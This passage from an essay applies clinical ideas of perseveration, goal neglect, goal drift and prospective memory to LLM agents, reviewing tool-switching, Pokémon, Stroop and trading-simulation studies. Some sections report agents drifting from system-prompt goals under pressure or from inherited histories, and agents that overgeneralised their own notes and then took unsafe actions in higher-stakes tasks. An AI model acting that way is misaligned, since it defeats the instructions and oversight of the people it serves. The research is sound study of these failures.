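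The adaptive prompt gave roughly the opposite instructions. The agent was to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and not mix groups in one turn. GPT-5.5's Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86, the largest gain in the study, but much of that gain probably came from the ban on mixing, since the model had rarely missed the working group before. DeepSeek's smaller gain is better evidence that an instruction can relieve perseveration. When the working group changed to C, DeepSeek had left it out on 36% of turns, and this fell to zero with the adaptive prompt. In one run it tried B, A and C in a single turn, found that C worked, and used only C from then on.

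The prompt barely helped Gemini or MiMo, and after a change to C, MiMo missed the working group slightly more often than before. Advice about when to leave a group may do little for an agent that has never settled on one. This doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini had settled in most runs.

Even DeepSeek and Gemini may have had more than one difficulty. *The rat's not for turning*, a review of inflexibility, discusses perseveration alongside learned non-reward, a reluctance to choose options that have gone unrewarded. Any agent that had tried group C in the first 40 turns had seen it fail. When B stopped working, Gemini sent 74% of its calls to the right group if that was A, but only 23% if it was C. It had to leave B in both cases, so trouble leaving B can't explain the difference. C's earlier failures could explain it, but so could a persistent habit of using A. A version of the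 task in which a new group, D, becomes the right one would help separate these explanations. If the agent readily tries D, C's earlier failures were the obstacle, and if it stays with A or B, it is perseverating.

The study is small, with four models, a few extra runs of a fifth, and no more than 16 runs per model on any path. The adaptive prompt had only eight runs per model. The tools were simulated, each group of tools worked perfectly or not at all, and the agent arranged much the same meeting 90 times. Ye repeated part of the test in a second harness, with four runs each for three of the models, and each model kept its characteristic pattern. Ye suggests that more capable models tend to hedge where weaker ones miss the working group, but four models are too few to establish this.

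### Why good card sorters can fail with tools

Hao and colleagues found human-level switching in 2024 models, while Ye found perseveration in 2026 models. The two results are compatible because the models in the card test had much more help. Hao and colleagues told them that the rule would depend on number, colour or shape, and that it would never combine these. Without the second statement, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5. Ye's agents had descriptions of the three groups, but nobody told them that the groups were what mattered or that one might stop working.

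A card sorter also has to give one answer each time and is told immediately whether it was right. But Ye's agents could call several tools, get a usable time from another source, or attribute the problem to the calendar. In the successful card conditions, the instructions also made the model state its guess about the rule before each choice, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning at turn 41 consisted of fragments.

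Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the models did about as well on Hao and colleagues' version about alien planets, which replaced shapes, colours and numbers with orbits, atmospheres and moons. This rules out recall of the familiar cards, though a model could still recognise the structure of the test. The gap between the two studies resembles the gap between how Shallice and Burgess's patients performed on standard tests and on errands.

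### Loops in Pokémon

During its 78 hours in Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated several behaviours that resemble perseveration, but each needs its own explanation. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that the agent tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, inched along solid walls in search of exits, and always took a wrong route because it was shorter than the right one. An agent may go back to a beaten trainer because it has lost the record of the battle, and it may search a wall because it can't see that the wall is solid. The wrong route is the best candidate for perseveration, but only if the agent still had access to a record that the route had failed. If it didn't, taking the shorter path was a reasonable choice every time.

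Claude Opus 4.5 later spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the outside of a gym. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that the agent knew it had to cut something to get in and tried to cut through the roof, but kept overlooking the tree it needed to cut. It eventually left to do another part of the game, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the right tree almost at once.

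That return is the most informative part of the episode. The model's weights had not changed, so the agent had already been capable of finding the tree. But the text in its context window had changed, and no longer included days of failed circuits or, perhaps, the idea about the roof. The agent may also have been lucky, since this happened only once.

Google saw a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro's run. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though *Gemini 2.5* calls the observation anecdotal. If the observation is right, the length of the history is part of the cause, and an investigator can vary it.

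### Other reasons for repeating an action

**Copying.** A language model learns in training to continue a text to fit what came before. A history with forty circuits of a gym may therefore make a forty-first more likely, whatever the agent has concluded about the gym. To test this, an investigator can replace the forty attempts with one sentence that preserves the result, such as "Forty circuits of the building found no entrance", and restart the run. If the agent then tries something else, the repeated text was sustaining the loop. Ye's runs would suit this test because the full history stayed in the context window, but Ye did not try it.

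**Too little exploration.** An agent can also loop because it has not found anything better to do. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this from actions alone. Agents move around a grid, learn what is in a cell only by entering it, and have to complete a set of symbols in the right order. A step is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination, such as an unvisited cell or a symbol that is ready to complete. It is an exploration error if no symbol is ready, an exploitation error if the agent only needs to use what it already knows, and both if either exploring or exploiting would have been sensible.

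This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. When there is more than one destination, Park and colleagues therefore also use a stale score:

S = c + e + n

The score S covers the agent's path since it last made progress. The term *c* counts loops and equals the number of different connections the agent has used, minus the number of different cells, plus one. An agent that walks once around a block of four cells uses four connections, so *c* is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. An agent that walks through four cells in a straight line uses three connections, so *c* is 0. The term *e* counts each use of a connection after the second, and *n* counts each visit to a cell after the second, so an agent can enter a dead end and come back without penalty. Any step that raises S is an error.

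Across 13 models, exploration error on a logarithmic scale accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, and exploitation error for less than 1%. A strong link with exploration error is to be expected, because an agent in this task can't reach a goal it has not found. The harness experiments are more useful. Park and colleagues gave the agent an organised record of the map and the symbols, built from information it had already received from the environment. GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. The record included no instruction to change approach, so much of the agent's circling probably came from losing track of where it had been.

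A list of untried options can also help agents stop repeating themselves. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a limited budget for noisy laboratory measurements. Three used most of it to retest the same candidates, and a list of untried candidates reduced this repetition. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that agents in four puzzle games kept repeating similar moves without testing other objects in view.

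Agents can also commit too early, before they have found a routine that works. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), each agent chose one of two partners to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. Most agents picked one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse partner. Training may contribute to this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that the share of important places and objects that the small model Qwen3-4B discovered in unfamiliar environments fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after it was trained on specific tasks.

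An investigator can distinguish perseveration from a lack of exploration by giving the agent a list of untried options without recommending any. An agent that simply hadn't thought of alternatives should pick one, so perseveration is more likely if the agent reads the list and returns to the old routine.

An agent with a **false belief** about the world can have good reason to repeat itself. MiMo had no reason to try group C if it believed that the calendar was full. *OPINE-World* describes a game in which the agent tested too little on early levels, formed a wrong idea of how the game worked, and then applied that idea to a later level. To test for this, the investigator can correct the belief and change nothing else. If the agent switches at once, its ability to change course was intact.

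An agent acting on a false belief can still be perseverating. An agent that tries once to cut through a roof has made a bad guess, but if it still believes in the idea after days of failure, it has failed to revise a belief despite feedback, much as a patient keeps using a sorting rule after it stops working. The investigator then has to find out whether the agent ever read those failures as evidence against the belief.

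### Giving up too soon

Claude Opus 4.7, which finally completed Pokémon Red, had the opposite fault of switching too readily. Viewers noticed that it changed tactics quickly when it seemed stuck, which helped within a puzzle, but it also left puzzles it could have solved. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get a move that lights up the cave. The trip was unnecessary because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. It wasted many steps going back and forth between several areas in this way.

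The nearest clinical term, failure to maintain set, fits only loosely because a patient with that problem abandons a rule that is working, whereas Opus 4.7 left puzzles that were not going well. Leaving was sometimes right. In Silph Co., for example, the agent mistook a door for a conveyor belt, gave up, and worked out how to use its card key only after it came back.

Loops and premature switching may therefore both depend on how much failure an agent tolerates before it tries something else. An agent that tolerates too much might circle a gym for four days, while one that tolerates too little might leave Rock Tunnel for no good reason. A prompt to switch as soon as something fails could therefore stop the loops but cause premature switching. Ye's test would not detect this, because a failed tool stays broken until the next scheduled change, so switching at once is always right. A fair test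 would add tools that sometimes fail by chance, and would count both how often the agent stays with a broken tool and how often it leaves a good one. The agent has become better at switching only if one count falls and the other does not rise.

### How far perseveration transfers

Perseveration describes the behavior of some agents well. DeepSeek and Gemini settled on a group of tools, received failure messages when it stopped working, and went back to it. MiMo and GPT-5.5 do not fit this pattern, although all four agents had a low Φ. The Pokémon loops count as perseveration only under the broader clinical scoring, because the agents were repeating strategies that had never worked.

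The functional evidence is more limited. DeepSeek did no better when the failure message was clearer, much as some patients keep sorting by an old rule after hearing "wrong", but that result comes from four runs. It improved greatly when the prompt told it what to do after a failure, but Ye did not give patients the same instruction. A very long context may also have an effect, but this has no obvious parallel in patients, who do not review every previous sort before choosing the next card.

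Almost nothing supports the comparison at the level of mechanism. *The future of neuropsychology is digital, theory-driven, and Bayesian* attributes perseverative errors to the supervisory attentional system, which should step in after an error and change the routine. DeepSeek output "All failed" and then kept the same routine, which fits that description, but a model that was copying its own history could produce the same transcript. Hao and colleagues also had their models role-play people with impaired control. The models' scores fell, which the researchers suggest may point to a brain-like architecture for switching. But a model could imitate the impairment without having such an architecture, and Hao and colleagues warn that the models may have been reproducing stereotypes of patients.

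Prediction matters most to anyone who relies on an agent, and the early evidence is discouraging. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores on their hardest text version of card sorting with scores on a task-switching benchmark. The correlation across ten models was only 0.24, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance. Ye's categories might predict better because each implies different behavior. If a familiar library stops working halfway through a coding job, an agent like DeepSeek should do well until the change and then keep calling the old library. An agent like MiMo should mix several libraries from the start and fail if the one it needs isn't among them. An agent like GPT-5.5 should finish the job after some unnecessary calls.

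## Diagnosing lost goals: neglect, drift and forgotten intentions

An agent can change tactics readily and still be working on the wrong thing. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would begin to strengthen its Pokémon team, then abandon the training after a few injuries. At least four faults could look like this on a livestream. The goal may have dropped out of the text the model could read. It may still have been there without affecting what the agent did, which is goal neglect. A different goal may have replaced it, which engineers call goal drift. Or the agent may have postponed the training until its team had healed and then failed to resume it. That would be a failure of prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention at a later moment. (An agent that keeps its goal but picks a short-sighted step towards it has a planning problem instead.)

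### Asking the agent for its goal

The obvious first test is to ask the agent both what goal it was given and what goal it is pursuing now. These questions also remind the agent of its goal, so the investigator should put them to a saved copy of the run and discard the copy afterwards. An agent that has bought the wrong shares for twenty turns might answer the second question by inferring a goal from its purchases, even if it never adopted that goal.

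| Fault | Likely answers | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal gone from the context | Cannot give the original goal, or guesses | Search the text the model received, then put the goal back |
| Goal neglect | Gives the original goal both times | Remove the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes at all |
| Goal drift | Names a different or mixed goal as the one it is pursuing | Find the text that introduced the new goal, take it out and restart |
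| Failed prospective memory | Gives both the intention and its cue | When the cue comes, ask only whether anything is due |

Correctly stating a goal shows less in an agent than in a patient, because a patient who repeats a rule has shown that they remember it, whereas a model can read the rule from its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context window. A correct answer is good evidence that the goal is still available to the agent, but poor evidence that it influences what the agent does next.

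### People who could repeat the rule they ignored

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) defined goal neglect as disregarding a task requirement despite having understood it. Their best-known task, described in *Inattention and task switching performance*, takes only a few seconds per trial. Each trial starts with "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" on a screen. Ten pairs of letters or digits then flash by, one character on each side of a central dot, and the participant reads aloud the letters on the indicated side and ignores the digits. A plus or minus sign then appears for a fifth of a second. Plus means "watch right" and minus means "watch left" for the three remaining pairs, so the participant sometimes has to change sides.

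Some participants kept reading from the same side as if no sign had appeared, yet they could explain what the sign meant. Forgetting or misunderstanding the rule can't explain this, because stringent tests ensured that participants understood and remembered the instructions (*Binet's Error*). Duncan and his colleagues designed the task for patients with frontal damage, but they found the same failure in ordinary people (*Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*).

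Among ordinary people, neglect was closely related to general intelligence, the common factor behind a person's scores on many mental tests. Duncan and colleagues proposed that this factor largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. But frontal damage often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, a long-standing puzzle for this proposal. Duncan argues that IQ tests mix fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, with crystallised intelligence, which is what they have already learned. Frontal damage would mainly affect fluid intelligence.

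A language model can score well on an exam by drawing on its vast learned knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of whether it will neglect a goal. And if neglect goes with low fluid intelligence, an agent that neglects its goal may just be a weak model on a hard task. To show a more specific deficit, the investigator has to find equally hard tasks that the agent does well when no extra requirement competes for control.

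*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) describes a limit that depends on the total complexity of the instructions, regardless of how much a person has to do at any one moment. This suggests a more distinctive test for agents, which often have long system prompts full of rules for situations that never arise. If an agent neglects goals the way people do, deleting the irrelevant rules should make it follow the relevant ones better, even though its work is no easier.

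### Instructions that change nothing

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined how well a deployed agent followed its system prompt while it led people through reflective activities. The agent kept to countable rules, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. The prompt also told it to ask gently challenging follow-up questions, but it challenged people only 1.2% of the time, and more than half of them finished all four activities without being challenged once. The same model had run in two studies with different prompts. One instruction appeared only in the first prompt, and the agent behaved the same way with and without it. The two studies also had different participants, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is right to test whether an instruction changes the agent's behavior.

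When an instruction has no effect, the cause may be neglect, but the agent may also be unable to follow it, or its training may have made it too agreeable to challenge anyone. Giving the model the challenging question as its only task would rule out inability. Reluctance is harder to rule out, and Shallice and Burgess had a similar problem ruling out poor motivation in their patients.

Breaking a failure into stages can help diagnose it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave models two conflicting tasks and checked whether they recognised both, chose the right one and carried it out. When the small model Gemma 4 12B gave an answer that fitted neither task, it had failed to recognise the tasks in 53.9% of cases and had chosen wrongly between them in 6.2%. In the other 39.9%, it stated the right choice and then gave a wrong answer. These cases resemble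 goal neglect, but some may be ordinary mistakes. Testing the model on the chosen task alone would show how often it makes such mistakes.

### The Stroop test

Neglect is easiest to provoke when a habit competes with the goal. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a proposal that people do badly on tests of inhibition mainly because the goal isn't active enough to override a more automatic response. In the Stroop test, the classic example, a person sees the word "BLUE" printed in red and has to say "red" despite a lifelong habit of reading.

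Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave language models the Stroop test by showing them an image of a list of words and asking them to name the ink colours. The journal PNAS Nexus published the full study in June 2026. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in a list of five words, 57% in a list of ten and 15% in a list of forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76% at twenty words. Claude fell to 24% at forty words. People stay at around 95% even in tests of up to an hour. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, the models got almost none of the mismatched ones right.

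The study has good controls. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that accuracy was nearly perfect when strings of the letter X replaced the words. The models also read the words themselves almost perfectly. Their failure is therefore unlikely to come from poor colour vision or from losing their place in a long list.

Copying, which can also keep an agent in a loop, remains a possible explanation. Once a model has read a few words instead of naming their colours, it may repeat the pattern of its earlier answers and keep reading. Mixed lists would make this worse, since a matching word gives the same answer whether the model reads it or names its colour. To test for copying, an investigator could show the same forty-word image many times, in a fresh context each time, and ask about a single word. If accuracy recovers, the model's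 earlier answers caused many of the errors.

In January 2025, the study's researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten mismatched colour words without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. The researchers take this as a dissociation between recognising a task and performing it. The example is a good illustration, but it comes from one conversation, and it isn't goal neglect in Duncan's sense because nobody had given the model a goal.

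#### Old models and a claim about architecture

Readers on Reddit correctly complained that the main models were out of date by the time the study appeared. The researchers had posted a preprint in March 2025. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and, according to TechRadar, found only slight improvement. Newer models have since replaced those too.

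The broader conclusion is less secure than the data. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes transformer attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh different parts of their input, as "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Five models that failed in 2024 and 2025 can't establish a limit on every model with the same architecture. The Hangman result of Baldelli and colleagues is different because it rests on a proof that holds however good the model is. Patel partly concedes the point, telling Dolan that with more training data the models "could likely handle even larger contexts reliably", but would regard this as a skill for one task, not general control.

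Some models also solve the test by writing a program that reads the colours, and GPT-5 does so flawlessly. Patel considers this avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision to keep from reading, and says the same of step-by-step reasoning. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure inhibition. But someone who relies on an agent wants the right colours, and choosing a method that removes the conflict is arguably good control. Reasoning also greatly improved scores on conflicting letters for the models De Langis and colleagues tested, so forbidding it excludes much of what current agents do.

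Nobody seems to have repeated the long-list test with the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), tested six small open models on 100 images, 90 of which had a word that didn't match its ink colour. Only LLaVA named the ink more often than the word, and it did so in 54.4% of the mismatched images. The result for Qwen2-VL-7B depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Reading the word instead of naming the ink is evidently common in small models, but we can't infer from this how a model that can finish Portal would do.

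A repeat of the experiment should also look at the order in which the words appear. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that people do better on a mismatched word when the previous word was also mismatched. Patel and colleagues believe that models, unlike people, fail to raise their control after a mismatch. Comparing mismatched words that follow a mismatch with those that follow a match would test that belief more directly than a total score.

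### Drift in a trading simulation

In the Stroop test, a habit briefly overrides the goal, but over a long run an agent may come to serve a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by making agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each turn covers a quarter of a year, in which the agent reads news and messages and trades shares. No shares serve both this goal and the rival goal, profit, so researchers can tell from the trades which goal the agent is serving, without interpreting what it writes.

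Their main score compares a test run with a baseline run in which nothing pushes the agent away from its goal:

drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e

φ is the fraction of the available money that the agent invests in shares that serve its goal, measured in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If the agent invests 80% of the money in such shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure in the test run, its drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score, drift through inaction, measures the agent's failure to sell shares left over from an earlier goal.

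The pressure came from emails and news articles that criticised the fund's strategy but never ordered the agent to change it. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission shares. It had to check the fund's size itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched goals after 64 quarters of seeking profit, a history of roughly 90,000 tokens, and at worst left a few old shares unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

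At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal. In runs with both a change of goal and outside pressure, GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal most of the time. Its stated goal had changed along with its trades, so the original goal had been replaced, not neglected. Stated goals matched trades less closely in other models. After long profit phases without pressure, GPT-4o's trades drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but GPT-4o named a drifted goal less often. Some of the drift scored for GPT-4o may therefore be closer to neglect.

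Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift because they imitate the pattern in their history. Distance from the original instruction was not the main cause, since nearly all the drift scores were much lower when one long message made of a single repeated token replaced the whole profit phase. When random strings replaced the agent's own past turns, drift rose with the number of such turns. This fits the other evidence on loops, but an agent that imitates gibberish can't buy anything, which is scored as complete drift even though the agent has adopted no other goal. Most of the correlations in this test were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

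### Taking over another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in the same trading simulation. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every newer model kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the older GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, and it drifted from profit towards low emissions. They gave its entire history to a newer model, which managed the fund for ten more quarters.

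Many of the newer models continued the drift that GPT-4o mini had begun. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to profit. In a version where the goal changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did.

Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio as it stood in each quarter, so that an agent could recover:

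drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right shares − money in wrong shares) / total money

An agent with $75 million in the right shares and $25 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent has invested everything, its score is the fraction of the money in the wrong shares.

The transcripts show that very different faults can lie behind one score. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, Qwen wrote about "our commitment to sustainability" as its predecessor had, which looks like a replaced goal. When the goal changed during a run, most models named the new goal correctly and put new money into profitable shares, but did not sell the old green ones. In one run without an inherited history, Qwen wrote that all capital had to go towards maximising returns and identified two poor shares it could sell, but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". The prompt had told it to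 reallocate existing investments too, so this is close to what Duncan saw.

An investigator should first rule out a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini, for example, drifted when the prompt left out the sentence about existing investments and stopped drifting when the sentence was included, so the apparent neglect was due to an unclear instruction.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, so that each agent's history conflicted with its new instructions. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether these agents had overlooked the change or ignored it. Asking the agents to state the goal they had been given would have helped to distinguish the two. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, in one case after writing that it had "been doing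 the complete opposite of my mandate".

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill each patient was. Most models recovered when given GPT-4o mini's history, although Qwen still showed clear drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. A model might also be disposed to resist this goal, so an agent that moves the sickest patient forward may be rejecting the instruction rather than losing track of it.

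An agent can also inherit a wrong goal from its own notes. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users told agents during routine clean-up jobs to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents wrote notes for later sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the original instruction. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66–81% of later, higher-stakes tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, compared with under 1% without them. The agents were following their notes, so a stronger reminder to follow instructions might not help. The investigator needs to correct the note, but even that may not be enough if the earlier conversation is still in the context, because in some tasks the transcript had as much effect as the note.

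### Why no clinical term covers inherited drift

The closest clinical parallel is the capture error. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a test in which a patient works out the rule by which a blue circle moves from card to card. Four cards with a red circle then follow a different rule. The examiner explains that the red cards are irrelevant and that the blue circle will then continue as before. The first blue card after the interruption fits both rules, and some patients with frontal damage then continue with the red circle's rule.

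This resembles an agent that fails to return to its main goal after a temporary one. But the patient followed the red rule themselves, while the newer model in Menon and colleagues' experiment had done none of the trading, and had resisted the same pressure when it managed the fund from the start. A patient can't acquire another patient's last thirty decisions as their own memories. Some neurological patients imitate an examiner's gestures without being asked, but they can see that someone else is making the gestures, whereas nothing in the transcript shows the model that it didn't make the trades.

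A healthy person who takes over a colleague's files may also continue a bad policy, perhaps assuming that the employer approved it. An agent might treat its history as evidence of what the fund really wants. An investigator could test this by adding a line saying that another model made the earlier trades and nobody reviewed them. If the agent then returns to its goal, it was probably trusting the history too much. If it still follows the old pattern, copying is the likelier cause. In both cases, the failure is better described as contamination of the record, and the investigator should first examine where the record came from.

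### Intentions that wait for a cue

In 1999 the cellist Yo-Yo Ma left a valuable cello in the boot of a taxi. He still knew that he owned a cello and where it was, and would surely have said so if asked. *TriggerBench* (2026) uses the incident to illustrate prospective memory, which fails when nothing brings an intention to mind at the right moment.

Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced the standard laboratory test of prospective memory in 1990. The participant works on an ongoing task, such as memorising short lists of words, and is also told to press a key whenever a particular word appears. The experimenter fills the time before that word with other work and doesn't repeat the instruction. Afterwards, the experimenter asks what the participant was supposed to do. A participant who can't say has forgotten the content of the intention, while one who can say but never pressed the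 key has failed at the prospective part, which is remembering to act when the word appears. In another version, the participant has to act at a certain time, which tends to be harder because no cue appears on the screen.

*TriggerBench* makes a similar comparison in language models. Given identical contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, leading models answered about 98% of direct questions about facts, but did clearly worse when they had to bring up a fact unprompted at the right moment. The models could therefore still retrieve the facts from a long context, but the two tasks may differ in difficulty, so this isn't a full dissociation. The benchmark also includes situations in which no reminder is due. Without them, it would have rewarded some strong reasoning models that tended to remind the user of everything.

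Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which a person plays through simulated days and has to remember errands along the way. The agent carries on with an activity for seven simulated days and decides at each point whether a postponed task is due. The researchers score it with F1, which combines recall (the share of due tasks that the agent carries out) and precision (the share of its actions that were due):

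F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that does eight of ten due tasks but also acts eight times when nothing is due has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4, reached 65.1%. No support worked best for all models, which suggests that the models failed for different reasons.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) stretches the term further. It gave models a formatting rule and a problem in the same prompt, and compliance with the rule fell by 2–21% compared with prompts that had no problem to solve. There is hardly any delay between reading the rule and applying it, so much of this drop is better described as interference from doing two things at once. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the answer and hardly at all for rules about what to avoid. Only the ending rules require the model to start something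 after its attention has been on the problem. Some formatting rules also interfered with solving the problem, and accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 93% to 27%.

For a long-running agent, the investigator can save the run just before the cue and restart it with a bare question, such as "Is anything due now?" If the agent then does the right thing, it had kept the intention, but the cue had not triggered it. The investigator also needs to ask the question when nothing is due, since an agent might respond by doing every task on its list. Putting the requirement in force from the start helps to separate this fault from goal neglect, because an agent that still ignores the requirement has neglected it.

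If triggering is the problem, a separate list of intentions and their cues should help. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system with such a list that first checks whether a cue has arrived and then decides whether to act. The system outperformed existing memory systems on delayed intentions while limiting unnecessary interventions. Removing the list from a working agent would be a more specific test.

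### How well the three constructs transfer

| Construct | Descriptive | Functional | Mechanistic | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal neglect | Good in some runs | Largely untested | No evidence | Weak |
| Goal drift, compared with capture errors | Fair for the agent's own history, poor for an inherited one | Partial | No evidence | Weak |
| Prospective memory | Good | Promising | Doubtful | Unproven |

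Goal neglect describes an agent well only when it was given a clear instruction, stated the right goal and still acted otherwise. Qwen's unsold shares fit this description better than the Stroop results do, because Patel and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, not whether the models could still state the instruction. The functional evidence would be stronger if irrelevant rules made agents neglect relevant ones, as Duncan's work implies. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* found that models complied less as constraints accumulated, but they had to follow all of them, so the result can't separate the effect of complex instructions from that of a heavier workload.

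An interfering history has a similar effect on agents and on some frontal patients, which is partial evidence that drift is functionally similar in the two. But an agent's drift is hard to predict from other tests. In Menon and colleagues' tests, models that put the system prompt above a user's contrary request were not reliably better at resisting drift. Qwen was fairly good at following the system prompt but bad at resisting drift, while the Gemini models sided with the user but often recovered from drift. Results from the trading fund setting also didn't carry over well to the emergency room setting.

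Prospective memory has the strongest functional parallel between people and models, since distraction hurts both and explicit cues help both. The mechanism is probably different, because a person stops thinking about an intention while busy with something else, whereas a model processes the text of the intention again on every call. An agent also can't tell how much time has passed between calls unless the harness supplies a clock, so remembering to act at a certain time is even less like the human case. The concept could still be useful for prediction. An agent with weak prospective memory should forget to run a final check after a long coding job, but remember if a failed build prompts it. It should also improve much more with an alarm than with a longer context window.

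## Diagnosing poor planning: forming a plan and carrying it out

An agent can remember its goal and keep working toward it, but do so badly. It may have chosen steps that don't lead to the goal, lost its place in a good plan, or carried out well-chosen steps incorrectly. Neuropsychologists study such failures with puzzles in which people move balls or disks between pegs. In 2025, one of these puzzles started a public dispute about whether AI models can reason.

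### Tower tests

In the Tower of London, which Shallice introduced in 1982, three coloured balls sit on three pegs of different heights. The examiner shows the patient a target arrangement, and the patient has to reach it in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the patient has to move a stack of disks of different sizes to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255.

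Examiners count the problems a patient solves in the fewest possible moves, the extra moves and the broken rules. They also time the pause before the first move and the pauses after it. A patient who starts at once and then hesitates before every later move has probably begun without a full plan.

A patient who makes extra moves may never have found the right sequence, may have found it and lost track of it after the third move, or may have reached for the wrong ball on impulse. In one version of the Tower of London, the patient only has to say how many moves a problem needs, without moving the balls. This makes the plan harder to hold in mind, because the patient has to imagine every arrangement along the way.

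Psychologists also disagree about whether the Tower of Hanoi measures planning. The solver sometimes has to move a disk away from the peg where it must end up. In 1995 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman argued that patients with frontal damage fail at these moves in particular, and that this explains their scores better than a general inability to look ahead. Among the students in Miyake's study, Tower of Hanoi scores depended mainly on inhibition, which fits that account. Solvers who know the standard method (move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, then put the rest back on top) also hardly have to plan.

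### The quarrel over eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks, and beyond that they solved nothing. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same point when the prompt included the solution method.

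That last result suggests that finding a plan was not the models' main difficulty. But the task differed from the clinical version, in which a patient sees the disks after each move. The models had to write the full list of moves in one answer and keep track of the disks themselves. The researchers also accepted any valid solution, so extra moves, the main clinical sign of poor planning, did not lower a model's score.

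Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments were at fault. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the experiments still gave models a zero for failing to solve it. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

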